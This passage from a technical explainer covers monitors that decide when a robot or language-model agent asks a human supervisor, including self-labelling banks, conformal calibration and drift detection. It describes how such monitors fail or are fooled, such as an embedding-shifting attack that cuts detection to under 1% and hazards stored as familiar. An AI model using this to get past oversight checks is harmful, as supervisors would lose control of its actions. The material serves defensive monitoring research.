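
The table gives the paper's settings for a 10,000-step run, ignoring constants. The last column shows how long a run must be for random requests to take up only a tenth of its steps.

| Dimensions | Radius ε | Random requests k | Run length for k to be 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 0.43 | 6,600 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.91 | 9,600 | 10²⁰² |
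| 300 | 0.97 | 9,800 | 10⁶⁰² |

At ten decisions a second, a run of 10²² steps would last about 30 trillion years. In 300 dimensions, the robot would ask on 98% of its steps. If no two states were more than 1 apart, a radius of 0.97 would also be useless, because one approved case would cover nearly every state.

The constants make the problem worse. In ten dimensions, if the states fit within a diameter of 1, the paper's covering bound is about five million requests per action for a run of only 10,000 steps. This is a worst-case upper limit, and a real robot's scenes would be far more clustered. Still, an engineer can't get a usable radius by putting an embedding's number of dimensions into these formulas. The 2024 version also uses ε differently. Its radius is $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, so for ten dimensions and 10,000 steps, ε is about 0.00016 and the radius is about 0.42.

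An embedding with 300 numbers may vary in far fewer than 300 independent ways. For example, a robot's scenes might depend mainly on its position, the lighting and the people nearby. The number of independent ways is called the intrinsic dimension. The covering argument depends on the region the states occupy, so a low intrinsic dimension would reduce the number of separate cases. Even with three dimensions, though, the formula gives about 3,200 random requests in 10,000 steps.

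Published estimates of intrinsic dimension are sometimes high, and they aren't reliable. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates from 25 to 122 for the tables of word-piece embeddings in two language models. At 25 dimensions, the formula still gives about 8,400 random requests. The paper argues that a cluster of unusually short embeddings can push such estimates too high.

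Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found the opposite bias. Common estimators gave values that were too low, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. The estimates also rose through the early layers of many networks, although the researchers prove that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. An engineer therefore shouldn't use such an estimate to choose a layer or decide how many supervisors to hire.

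Counting cases directly is better. The engineer can take two weeks of logs and run the greedy selection used for compression until every logged scene is within ε of a kept one, then repeat this with four weeks. If the number of kept scenes barely grows, the robot has probably seen most of what the building contains. If it nearly doubles, requests will continue. A good initial reference set also reduces requests. Plaut and colleagues start with no data, but expect that an initial data set would remove the need to cover the whole space with requests.

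### When similar cases need different answers

The 2025 paper defends local generalization with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better embedding would place the two spots far apart. This answer is reasonable in theory because the algorithm needs only the distances, not the embedding itself. But a working monitor has to get those distances from an actual network, which may have learned to ignore the detail that matters. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that perfect distances are as hard to get as a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

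Water on a floor may change only a few reflections in a camera image. If those reflections barely change the embedding, no radius around an approved case can separate the hazard from ordinary variation. Text has the same problem. "Copy the records to the old drive" and "move the records to the old drive" differ by one word, but only the second removes the originals.

Another proof in the 2024 paper uses a mentor who takes one action inside a single short section of a line and a different action everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. This policy is simple, but it breaks local generalization. An agent that rarely asks for help will probably never ask inside the special section, so it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake during a long run.

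Caches for language models provide some practical evidence on how well similarity works. These systems store earlier questions and reuse an answer when a new question is close enough. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), research on vCache, one such system, found that correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily in similarity and that the best threshold varied widely from one stored entry to another. *KGCache* (2026) reuses the facts retrieved for similar questions. On one of its two data sets, the average overlap between the facts for matched questions was below 100% at every threshold that produced matches. The final answers still scored within 1.2 percentage points of those produced without the cache, so an imperfect match isn't always harmful.

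The mentor can also be wrong, and the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If a supervisor hastily approves a hazard, that mistake extends to every scene within the radius. *Many Steps into One* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested a cache modelled on vCache. The cache's error limit applies to disagreement with the language model that supplied the answers, but in these tests the model was often wrong, and so were 62% to 92% of the reused answers. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

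### Choosing the radius by the cost of a miss

A practical radius has to balance the burden of asking against the harm that asking might prevent. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses this trade-off for an agent deciding whether a change in a user's apparent preferences is genuine or planted by an attacker. Asking the user carries a fixed penalty, and the answer may be wrong. The agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer, with the penalties for asking and for error on the same scale.

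For a robot, a miss costs much more than a needless stop. Let $c$ be the cost of a request, $C$ the cost of an accident, and $q$ the chance that the reviewer overlooks a hazard. At distance $r$, borrowing an approval adds an expected cost of up to $LrC$. Asking costs $c$ and prevents a share $1-q$ of that harm. Asking is therefore worthwhile at distances beyond

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{L\,C\,(1-q)}$$

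If a request costs $2, a wrecked robot costs $5,000, the supervisor overlooks one hazard in five, and $L$ is 0.42, the radius should be about 0.0012. The original radius of 0.20 would make sense only if an accident cost about $30. The formula also gives a larger radius when the supervisor is less reliable, because asking then prevents less harm. An unreliable supervisor is therefore a reason to improve the review or forbid the action before relying on the larger radius.

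$L$ is the hardest number to obtain. The engineer can estimate it by finding nearby pairs of cases that need different actions, dividing the added risk by the distance for each pair, and taking the largest result. The true value may be higher, because the log may not contain the worst pair. One bad pair can also make the radius too small to be practical for the whole building. At a radius of 0.0012, the robot would probably stop for small changes of light in an empty corridor.

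Using different radii for different entries solves part of this problem, as the cache results and the five-point example suggest. The dry mat could have a radius of 0.06, half its distance from the known puddle, while ordinary corridor scenes keep a radius of 0.20. A new entry should start with a small radius, which the engineer can enlarge after reviewers have approved scenes farther out and found no hazards there.

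The radius should also depend on the action. A robot that slows down unnecessarily loses only a few seconds, so one approval can cover many scenes. Driving down a ramp should have a much smaller radius. For a language-model agent, the monitor should require an exact match on the command, its target and any options that change its effect, and use similarity only for the surrounding context. Permanent deletion can have a radius of zero, so the agent asks every time.

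Before release, an engineer can try several radii on logged cases and count both the requests and the misses. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source benchmark for comparing rules about when to ask, with simulated experts in a range of environments. A simulated expert can answer thousands of requests without getting tired, so the final choice of radius also has to account for how many requests the site's supervisors can review carefully.

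## Letting the monitor label its own cases

Careful reviews take time, so some monitors update their stored examples without review. The monitor scores each new input and stores those with the clearest scores, treating each score as a correct label. Labelling cases this way takes almost no effort, and any scene the robot encounters can be used. But if the monitor mistakes a puddle for ordinary floor, storing that example makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

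Unlabelled inputs can help an engineer set a monitor's threshold. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which normal scores form a bell curve around 0 and abnormal scores form a narrower one around 2. An engineer who knows only the normal curve might set the threshold at 1.96, which misses nearly half of the abnormal inputs. With an estimate of the abnormal curve from recent inputs, the engineer could lower the threshold to 1.35. The monitor would then catch 90% of the abnormal inputs and still accept 91% of the normal ones.

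The AdaODD method adds inputs it confidently labels as normal or abnormal to a single set. Storing a suspected abnormal input as an ordinary entry would make similar inputs look familiar, so AdaODD multiplies distances to suspected abnormal entries by a constant. In the paper's example, an abnormal input at (2, 2) is 1.41 from its closest stored neighbour, which is above the threshold of 1, so the monitor raises an alarm. Storing another abnormal input at (2.5, 2.5) cuts that distance to 0.71, and the monitor would then accept the first input. With a constant of 3, the score becomes 2.12 and the monitor raises the alarm again.

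### A queue of suspected abnormal inputs

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, put suspected abnormal inputs in a separate unfamiliar-example bank and leave the reference set fixed. Written so that higher means less familiar, their score is

$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}_{5}(x,U)-\mathrm{sim}_{K}(x,M)$$

The first term is the cosine similarity between the input and its fifth-closest entry in the bank $U$. The second is the input's cosine similarity to its $K$-th closest entry in the reference set $M$, with $K$ between 5 and 100 depending on the data.

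Suppose a fallen ladder has a similarity of 0.70 to the reference set and 0.40 to the bank, which gives a score of 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. Once the bank holds five views of similar ladders, the ladder's similarity to the bank might rise to 0.95 and the score to 0.25, making the monitor more sensitive to ladders without retraining.

The bank is a fixed-size priority queue that ranks entries by how little they resemble the reference set. When the queue is full, a new input enters only if it looks less familiar than the most familiar-looking entry, which it replaces. The researchers initially fill the queue with crops of training images that the classifier can barely recognise.

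The table compares OODD with a detector that uses only the distance to the nearest normal examples. It shows the percentage of abnormal images each detector missed when set to accept 95% of normal images. "Far" abnormal images differ greatly from the normal ones, as handwritten digits do from photographs, and "near" ones are more similar.

| Normal images | Abnormal images | Nearest-neighbour detector | OODD |
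|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Far | 53.7 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 61.2 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | Far | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | Far | 34.1 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 70.9 | 71.4 |

OODD helped most with far images on CIFAR-100, where TULIP, an earlier method that also works at test time, missed 58.2%. On near images from ImageNet-1K, OODD gave no benefit, and TULIP did better, missing 65.0%. OODD also helped when three kinds of abnormal image arrived one after another, missing 36% to 38% on average, depending on the order, compared with 55% without the bank.

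The bank works less well when it is too large for the number of abnormal inputs. Yang and colleagues found that a very long queue accumulates normal images and detection declines. In another test, they mixed 100 abnormal images with 10,000 normal ones. If the queue held 2,048 entries, as in their main ImageNet tests, the abnormal images could fill at most 5% of it. The AUROC still settled after fluctuating somewhat early on.

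In a quiet month, the scenes least familiar to a delivery robot may be rare but harmless, such as a fire drill. The queue would store the drill as abnormal and keep it until enough stranger scenes pushed it out. The robot would be even more likely to stop during the next drill.

Yang, Feng and colleagues argue in *TINS* (2026) that OODD and similar methods largely overlook this kind of contamination. Their method uses CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, to turn each suspected abnormal image into a text embedding. It stores the embedding only if, for every normal class, the class's name is more similar to the class's average image than the embedding is. The averages come from 16 labelled images per class and never change.

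With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, TINS missed 6.7% of abnormal images, compared with 18.8% for OODD. Without its safeguards, TINS missed 44.3%, more than the 25.4% missed by an earlier method with a fixed list of abnormal labels. Most of the improvement came from a scoring rule that prevents a growing bank from raising every score. Keeping candidates away from the normal averages then reduced misses from 9.9% to 6.7%. TINS does need gradient updates, because it optimises each new text embedding for 30 steps.

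### Two banks for graphs

A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds. BaCa, the method in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), keeps one bank of suspected normal graphs and another of suspected abnormal ones. It first uses a trained network's scores to divide each batch into two groups. Within each group, it estimates how likely different points are to be linked, blends these estimates and generates synthetic graphs from the blends. The banks store embeddings of graphs near the boundary between the groups.

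The researchers tested BaCa on ten pairs of graph collections, treating one of each pair as normal and the other as abnormal. Averaged over five runs, its AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.769 for GOODAT, an earlier test-time method. BaCa had the best published result on seven pairs. On one pair of molecule collections, the original network scored 0.776. Adding only the normal bank raised this to 0.847, adding only the abnormal bank raised it to 0.857, and adding both raised it to 0.865.

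BaCa leaves the original network unchanged but trains a small attention module during operation, using the banks' contents as labels. A wrongly stored graph can affect the module's weights as well as the bank, and deleting the graph later won't undo the change to the weights.

### How mistakes accumulate

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out when a self-labelled bank stays mostly correct and when mistakes take over. The central quantity is the bank's impurity, ρ, the share of its entries that are wrong. Wrong entries are normal inputs in an unfamiliar-example bank and abnormal inputs in a reference set.

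Suppose a bank holds $n$ entries, of which $m$ are wrong, so ρ = $m/n$. The monitor adds $k$ more, of which $w$ are wrong. The new impurity is

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\frac{m+w}{n+k}=\rho+\frac{k}{n+k}\left(\frac{w}{k}-\rho\right)$$

For example, a bank with 10 wrong entries out of 100 has an impurity of 0.10. If the next ten additions include four wrong ones, the impurity rises to 14/110, or about 0.127. Impurity rises when the share of wrong entries among the additions is higher than in the existing bank, and falls when it is lower.

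The additions may themselves depend on the bank. If normal corridor scenes have entered the unfamiliar-example bank, other corridor scenes look more abnormal and are more likely to enter too. Balachandran models the expected share of wrong additions as a straight line, capped at 1:

$$q(\rho)=a+b\rho$$

Here $a$ is the error rate when the bank is perfectly clean, and $b$ measures how strongly existing mistakes produce new ones. The impurity stops changing, on average, when the additions are exactly as impure as the bank:

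$$a+b\rho^*=\rho^*\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \rho^*=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a$ = 0.05, the impurity settles at 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 when $b$ = 0.5 and at 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 when $b$ = 0.90. When $b$ = 0.95, it settles at 0.05/0.05 = 1, so almost every entry is eventually wrong. A small increase in the feedback can therefore ruin a bank that had seemed acceptable when $b$ is close to 1. If $b$ is 1 or more, any error rate above zero eventually fills the bank with mistakes.

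A bank can also recover under this model. With $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.5, a bank that starts with 30% wrong entries improves because only 20% of the additions are wrong. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) proves that the error rate of a self-labelled bank never falls, but the proof depends on the assumption that new labels are always at least as error-prone as the bank.

Two other studies suggest that the assumption often fails. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) tested memories that help an image classifier recognise known classes. Even when every initial entry belonged to the wrong class, the share of correct entries rose to 66% with one network and 73% with another. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) studied anomalies in tables of data and found that the accuracy of self-assigned labels fluctuated on four data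 sets instead of falling steadily. Filtering out 40% of the labels as suspect gave the best average result over 15 data sets. In the first study, CLIP's fixed knowledge of the classes may have helped correct the memory, so neither result shows that a novelty monitor without such knowledge would recover.

Balachandran proves that a bank can have two stable levels of impurity if the relationship is S-shaped instead of straight. A small increase in the pressure towards errors could then push the bank suddenly from the low level to the high one, and reversing that increase might not bring it back. The experiments didn't test this.

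### What happened in 96 settings

Balachandran ran self-labelling detectors on 96 combinations of network and data, covering images, text and scanned documents. Abnormal inputs made up 1% to 50% of the total and arrived either at random or in bursts. The main comparison covers cases where they arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, which is closest to how a robot might encounter hazards.

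In those conditions, the AUROC of the detector with an unfamiliar-example bank fell by an average of 0.163 from its level before any updates. More than 90% of the bank's entries were normal inputs. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. The detector also raised almost no alarms at its fixed threshold, so someone who monitored only false alarms would have thought it was improving.

The detector that added self-labelled familiar examples to a reference set lost much less, 0.026 on average and 0.028 in the repeat. When only 1% of inputs were abnormal, few could enter the set by mistake, and its impurity stayed near zero. But the feedback grew with the share of abnormal inputs, with $b$ rising from 0.04 at 5% to 0.96 at 50%. A small average loss can also hide a serious failure. If the robot stores a single puddle as familiar, the AUROC over thousands of scenes may barely change,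 but the robot will keep driving into puddles.

For the unfamiliar-example bank, Balachandran measured $a$ and $b$ separately for each share of abnormal inputs. The last column applies the equilibrium formula to those measurements:

| Abnormal inputs | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

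The bank does worst when abnormal inputs are rare, mainly because the detector has to add normal inputs to it. If the detector must add seven inputs from every batch of 64 and 1% of inputs are abnormal, a batch contains 0.64 abnormal inputs on average, so at least 91% of the additions must be normal. Feedback contributes little at this rate, but it accounts for more of the errors at higher rates, when there are more abnormal inputs to store.

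Pooling all the measurements gives $a$ = 0.048 and $b$ = 0.947, which predicts an impurity of about 0.91. Balachandran rounds this to 1 and calls it complete poisoning. The theory also predicted the rate of abnormal inputs at which the bank would become mostly wrong, and the prediction fell within the planned tolerance in all 96 settings. This is a weak test, because the tolerance was a factor of about three and the observed rate was about 1%, the lowest tested.

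These detectors were simplified versions of the published ones. The tested version of OODD admitted a fixed share of every batch, and its decisions depended partly on the bank itself. Yang and colleagues' published version has no such quota and ranks candidates only against the fixed reference set. It should therefore avoid most of the feedback, though it can still collect rare normal inputs. The 0.163 loss is evidence against unrestricted self-labelling, but it doesn't measure how the published OODD would perform.

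Correct additions didn't help much either. Adding thousands of truly normal inputs to the reference set changed AUROC by less than 0.005. Abbas and colleagues obtained large gains from human-reviewed additions, but their reviewer corrected the detector's mistakes, often starting from a very small set, while Balachandran's sets may already have covered most normal variation. Balachandran's embeddings were also "whitened" (rescaled so that no direction dominates the distance), and the finding may not hold for other embeddings.

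A similar problem would limit self-labelling for the delivery robot. The monitor is most confident about empty corridors, which the reference set already covers. If it relied on its own score, it would never store the striped mat as familiar, because that score made the robot stop.

### Judging new cases against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy stops the bank of unfamiliar examples from influencing its own additions. Before deployment, the engineer collects a reserve of trusted normal examples and never updates it. A fixed scoring method compares each new input with this reserve, and only that comparison determines whether the input may enter the bank.

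The method, called WARDEN, converts each input's conformal p-value into an e-value. This is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for normal inputs, so a large value is strong evidence that an input is abnormal. The main tests used

$$e=0.1\,p^{-0.9}$$

WARDEN then applies a rule called e-BH to each batch. In a batch of $K$ inputs, it admits the $k$ with the strongest evidence if even the weakest of them satisfies

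$$e\ge\frac{K}{\delta k}$$

The rule chooses the largest $k$ that works. The target δ, set at 0.10, limits the expected share of wrong additions in each batch. Unlike a quota, the rule may admit no inputs. Since $k$ can't exceed $K$, every admitted input needs an e-value of at least 1/δ = 10, or a p-value of about 0.006 or less.

The main tests used batches of 64 and a reserve of 1,500 examples, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/1,501 and the highest possible e-value was about 72. Admitting one input requires an e-value of 64/(0.10 × 1), or 640, while admitting nine requires about 71 each. WARDEN therefore stores either no inputs from a batch or at least nine, and nine qualify only if every one looks stranger than everything in the reserve. If each input ranks just below the strangest reserve example, at least 17 are needed. This suits bursts, but a single fallen ladder would never enter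 the bank. Admitting one input alone would take a reserve of about 17,000 examples.

The rule limits wrong additions to an average of 0.62 per batch, whatever the bank contains. If the monitor adds five inputs per batch on average, at most about 12% of the bank can be wrong in the long run. If it adds only one, the limit is 62%, which is little protection. In the main tests, impurity reached at most 11.1% with the rule and exceeded 90% without it.

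The frozen reserve prevents the bank from degrading the detector, but the bank doesn't improve it. WARDEN ranks inputs by the original novelty score, so its AUROC can't change. It uses the bank for a second alarm, whose median contribution to the share of abnormal inputs caught was zero. Because the two alarms split the false-alarm allowance, WARDEN caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer abnormal inputs than the original score did with the whole allowance. An engineer who wants to improve detection would do better to omit the bank.

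The reserve also has to match current conditions. In the tests, it came from the same source as the normal inputs in the stream. If the delivery robot's reserve contains only summer scenes, an ordinary dark lobby in December may look abnormal, and WARDEN will then store that scene in the unfamiliar-example bank.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Balachandran proves that the limit on wrong additions holds even if an attacker can see the reserve, the program and the full history, and can choose the number, timing and content of the abnormal inputs. The remaining normal inputs must still come from the same source as the reserve.

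This guarantee limits only one kind of mistake, storing normal inputs as abnormal. It doesn't cover storing hazards as familiar, which is more dangerous for a robot. The proof works because an attacker can't control how normal inputs score against the reserve. But the wrong additions to a reference set would be the attacker's own inputs, which the attacker can make resemble the reserve. A monitor could still use a frozen reserve to block additions that look unlike the trusted examples, but this can't catch a hazard that looks like one of them.

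The guarantee doesn't cover detection either. In 12 settings, Balachandran tested an attack that moved each abnormal input's embedding towards its closest neighbour in the reserve. WARDEN caught 61.5% of abnormal inputs without the attack, 21.6% when the embeddings were moved a quarter of the way, 4.1% at halfway, and 0.4% at three-quarters. Every guarantee still held. The average false-alarm rate stayed below 6%, and the bank contained no wrong entries at any strength of attack.

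Hazards can also enter the familiar examples by accident. A hazard stored for nearest-neighbour matching hides similar hazards, but one whose score is used to calculate p-values can hide hazards of every kind. Suppose 99 ordinary scenes supply those scores, and a new scene scores higher than all of them. Its p-value is 1/100, so the monitor raises an alarm at a cut-off of 0.05. If five stored hazards with even higher scores are mixed in, the p-value becomes 6/105, or about 0.057, and the monitor no longer raises an alarm.

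Bashari and colleagues measured this second effect on image data. With 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate fell to 0.4%. With a clean set, the detector would have caught 1.96 times as many abnormal images. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% without looking at them removed unusual normal images along with abnormal ones and raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%.

Human labels worked much better. The researchers had the 50 highest-scoring examples labelled and removed only the confirmed outliers. Removing them let the detector catch 1.79 times as many abnormal images as it did with the contaminated set, while keeping false alarms at 0.8%. For the delivery robot, a supervisor could review the 50 strangest scenes in the set used for p-values, keeping the fire drill and removing a stored hazard.

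### When an old threshold gives too many alarms

Leaving everything frozen avoids these errors, but normal conditions can still change. In the same 96 settings, a threshold chosen on training data to give 10% false alarms gave 19.4% on new normal data. A robot could then stop at about one ordinary scene in five instead of one in ten. A threshold chosen on fresh data known to be normal gave 10.0%.

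The gap came mainly from a change in how much individual features varied. Correcting only the features' averages closed none of it. Correcting both the averages and the spread closed about 75% of the gap with labelled data, but only about 38% with estimates from the unlabelled stream.

Balachandran therefore proposes certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), which changes the threshold without trying to identify the normal inputs. Suppose a share $F$ of all scenes raises an alarm and a share $\pi$ is abnormal. The false-alarm rate among normal scenes is then at most $F/(1-\pi)$, which it reaches if every alarm is false. The monitor can therefore keep that rate at or below $\alpha$ by flagging at most a share $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of all scenes.

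The monitor doesn't know π, so CDC estimates it from p-values calculated against the old reserve. About half of all normal inputs should have p-values above 0.5, while most abnormal inputs should have low ones. A shortage of high p-values therefore suggests that some inputs are abnormal:

$$\hat\pi=1-\frac{\text{number of p-values above }0.5}{0.5\,n}$$

Suppose 1,900 of the last 4,000 scenes have p-values above 0.5. The estimate is 1 − 1,900/2,000, or 5%. CDC adds a margin for chance of $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2n)}$, where η is a small allowed probability of error. With η at 0.05, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so the upper estimate is 9.3%. For α = 0.10, the monitor could flag about 9.1% of all scenes. A second margin, for error in locating that percentile, lowers this to 6.9%, so CDC sets the threshold just below the 276 highest scores.

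The kind of drift in these tests makes the estimate of π safer. It raises normal scores and lowers their p-values, so CDC counts some drift as contamination and flags fewer scenes. But abnormal inputs that look ordinary can have high p-values and make the estimate too low. CDC's guarantee requires drift to raise the estimate at least as much as these inputs lower it, which nobody can check without labels. The engineer can instead set π to the highest contamination the monitor is designed to handle. The guarantee then needs no assumption about what the abnormal inputs look like, but the monitor may miss more of them.

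Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where at most 10% of inputs were abnormal and drift had raised the false-alarm rate by at least 20%. With CDC, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a target of 10%. CDC caught a median of 67% as many abnormal inputs as a threshold set with fresh labelled data. It kept false alarms below the target even when abnormal inputs came in bursts, although the basic proof assumes independent inputs. An extension of the proof covers bursts, but its margin is so wide that the monitor would flag nothing in a realistic case.

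### Why scores can't separate drift from contamination

CDC gives up some detection because harmless drift and real contamination can produce exactly the same scores. Suppose the original threshold flags 10% of normal scenes (α = 0.10), and compare two months in the delivery robot's building.

In the first month, new lighting makes more of the building look strange, but there are no hazards. Out of every 1,000 scenes, 145 score above the old threshold. In the second month, normal scenes score as they did before the new lighting, but 5% of all scenes are hazards, whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the strangest tenth of normal scenes. Out of every 1,000 scenes, 50 are hazards, all above the old threshold, and 950 are normal, of which 95 are above it. The total is again 145, and the scores have the same distribution as in the first month.

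The monitor has to use the same threshold in both months because it sees the same scores. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first month, it can flag only 100 of the 145 scenes. In the second month, that threshold catches the same fraction of the hazards, 100/145, or 69%. In general, the highest share that the monitor can catch in such a case is

$$\kappa=\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.10}{0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx0.69$$

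The ceiling is 92% with 1% hazards and 53% with 10% hazards. Someone with labels could use the old threshold in the second month and catch all 50 hazards, while still raising false alarms on 10% of normal scenes.

The 69% ceiling applies to hazards that score like unusual normal scenes. A monitor could catch more of the hazards with much higher scores, which are easier to separate. CDC's median of 67% is close to the ceiling partly by coincidence, because the test data was easier than this worst case, but CDC's margins for chance lowered the result. Removing the margin from the contamination estimate raised the median to 71%, but without the formal guarantee.

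A supervisor could usually distinguish the two months by reviewing a few scenes. If the supervisor checks ten randomly chosen scenes from the 145, all ten will be harmless in the first month. In the second month, about a third of the 145 are hazards, so the chance that all ten are harmless is about 1.2%.

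## Noticing when the environment or the reference set has drifted

Reviewing a few scenes can show whether new lighting or new hazards caused a rise in alarms, but someone first has to notice that conditions have changed. Three kinds of change can make a good monitor unreliable.

The building may change, for example when someone installs new lamps or winter darkens the lobby. The software may change too, and after an update to the embedding network, old entries can't be compared with new scenes. The reference set may also widen through additions that each look reasonable.

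Suppose someone leaves a box in the corridor. The scene scores 0.25, above the threshold of 0.20, and the supervisor rightly approves it. A week later there are two boxes, and this scene is 0.25 away from the approved one. After four such approvals, the newest entry can be 1.00 away from everything in the original set, five times the threshold. The monitor now accepts a corridor half full of boxes, even though nobody has decided that the robot may drive through one.

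An engineer can tell these changes apart by keeping two fixed collections of raw recordings, one of ordinary scenes and one of known hazards, and scoring both every week alongside new scenes.

| What changed | Old ordinary recordings, against the original set | This week's scenes, against the original set | Recorded hazards, against the current set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | Same scores | Higher scores | Same scores |
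| The embedding network | Scores jump on the day of the update | Scores jump | Scores jump |
| The reference set | Same scores | Same scores | Lower scores |

The scores in this table depend only on the scene, so they don't change when the robot policy is retrained. To detect a change in the policy, the engineer has to replay the old recordings through it and check whether it proposes different actions.

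In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) cites research in which a small drift in embeddings ruined the accuracy of safety classifiers while their confidence stayed high.

### A bet that nothing has changed

Scores vary from week to week even when conditions stay the same. An engineer who tests for a change every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will soon get one. A conformal test martingale allows endless checking with a single limit on false alarms. It works like a game in which an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that new scenes resemble old ones:

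1. Before each scene, the gambler chooses a bet, using only what earlier scenes showed.
2. The program ranks the new scene's novelty score among the earlier ones to get a conformal p-value, breaking ties at random.
3. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor that depends on the p-value.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the program raises a drift alarm.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the factor

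$$1+\eta\,(p-0.5)$$

where η is the bet. A negative η pays when p-values are low, meaning that scenes look strange. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It then averages 0.5, the factor averages 1, and no betting strategy can expect a profit.

Ville's inequality guarantees that if nothing changes, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If α is 0.05, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. A gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and stops on reaching 20 can't finish with more than 1 on average, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

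Suppose the gambler always bets η = −2, which makes the factor 2 − 2p, and the new lamps go on after the third scene:

| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Factor | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Wealth | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 1.97 | 3.15 | 5.99 | 10.78 | 20.48 |

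The drift alarm goes off at the sixth scene under the new lamps. One scene can at most double the wealth, so a single striped mat could never trigger the alarm. With this bet, though, a p-value of 1 would reduce the wealth to zero. Prinster and colleagues instead spread the wealth over bets of −1, 0 and 1.

The guarantee assumes exchangeable scenes, but neighbouring video frames aren't exchangeable. An engineer could use one randomly chosen scene per delivery, which would weaken the dependence between scenes but might not remove it.

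### How a growing pool hides the change

The standard method ranks each new scene against a pool of earlier ones, then adds it to the pool. After a change, the pool fills with changed scenes, so the next one looks ordinary by comparison. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

Suppose the pool holds 100 scenes under the old lamps, and every scene under the new lamps scores higher than all of them. The *k*-th new scene then has an average p-value of

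$$\frac{k}{2(100+k)}$$

This is 0.005 for the first new scene, 0.08 for the 20th, 0.25 for the 100th and 0.45 for the 900th. The building is still as different as it was on the first day, but the evidence of that difference has almost disappeared. Shaer and colleagues measured the same trend towards 0.5 in a simulated stream that changed at step 300.

Early changes are the hardest to catch because the pool contains few scenes from before the change. If the change precedes the first scene, all the scenes resemble one another and the gambler has no difference to bet on. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, detected no change in that case. When the change came soon after the start, they detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

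The drift test needs a separate, frozen reference set. If the engineer used the monitor's own set, the same problem would arise, because each approved scene under the new lamps would make the next one look less strange.

### Comparing with a frozen set

Freezing the set brings back the problem of an unlucky sample: if its scenes happen to be calmer than usual, the gambler can profit from that accident forever. Shaer and colleagues found that a test that ignored this problem gave too many false alarms, especially with small sets. Their remedy is a tax on every bet. In the notation of Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, the factor becomes

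$$1+\kappa\left[\eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)-|\eta|\,\epsilon\right],\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the size of the frozen set, η lies between −1 and 1, and κ is a constant that keeps the factor from becoming negative. The tax ε covers the likely error in the frozen set, and δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds ε. With δ at 0.05, the tax is 0.136 for 100 scenes and 0.043 for 1,000. With 1,000 scenes, the gambler can profit steadily only if the average p-value moves below 0.457 or above 0.543. If α is also 0.05, the chance of a false drift alarm is at most 9.75%.

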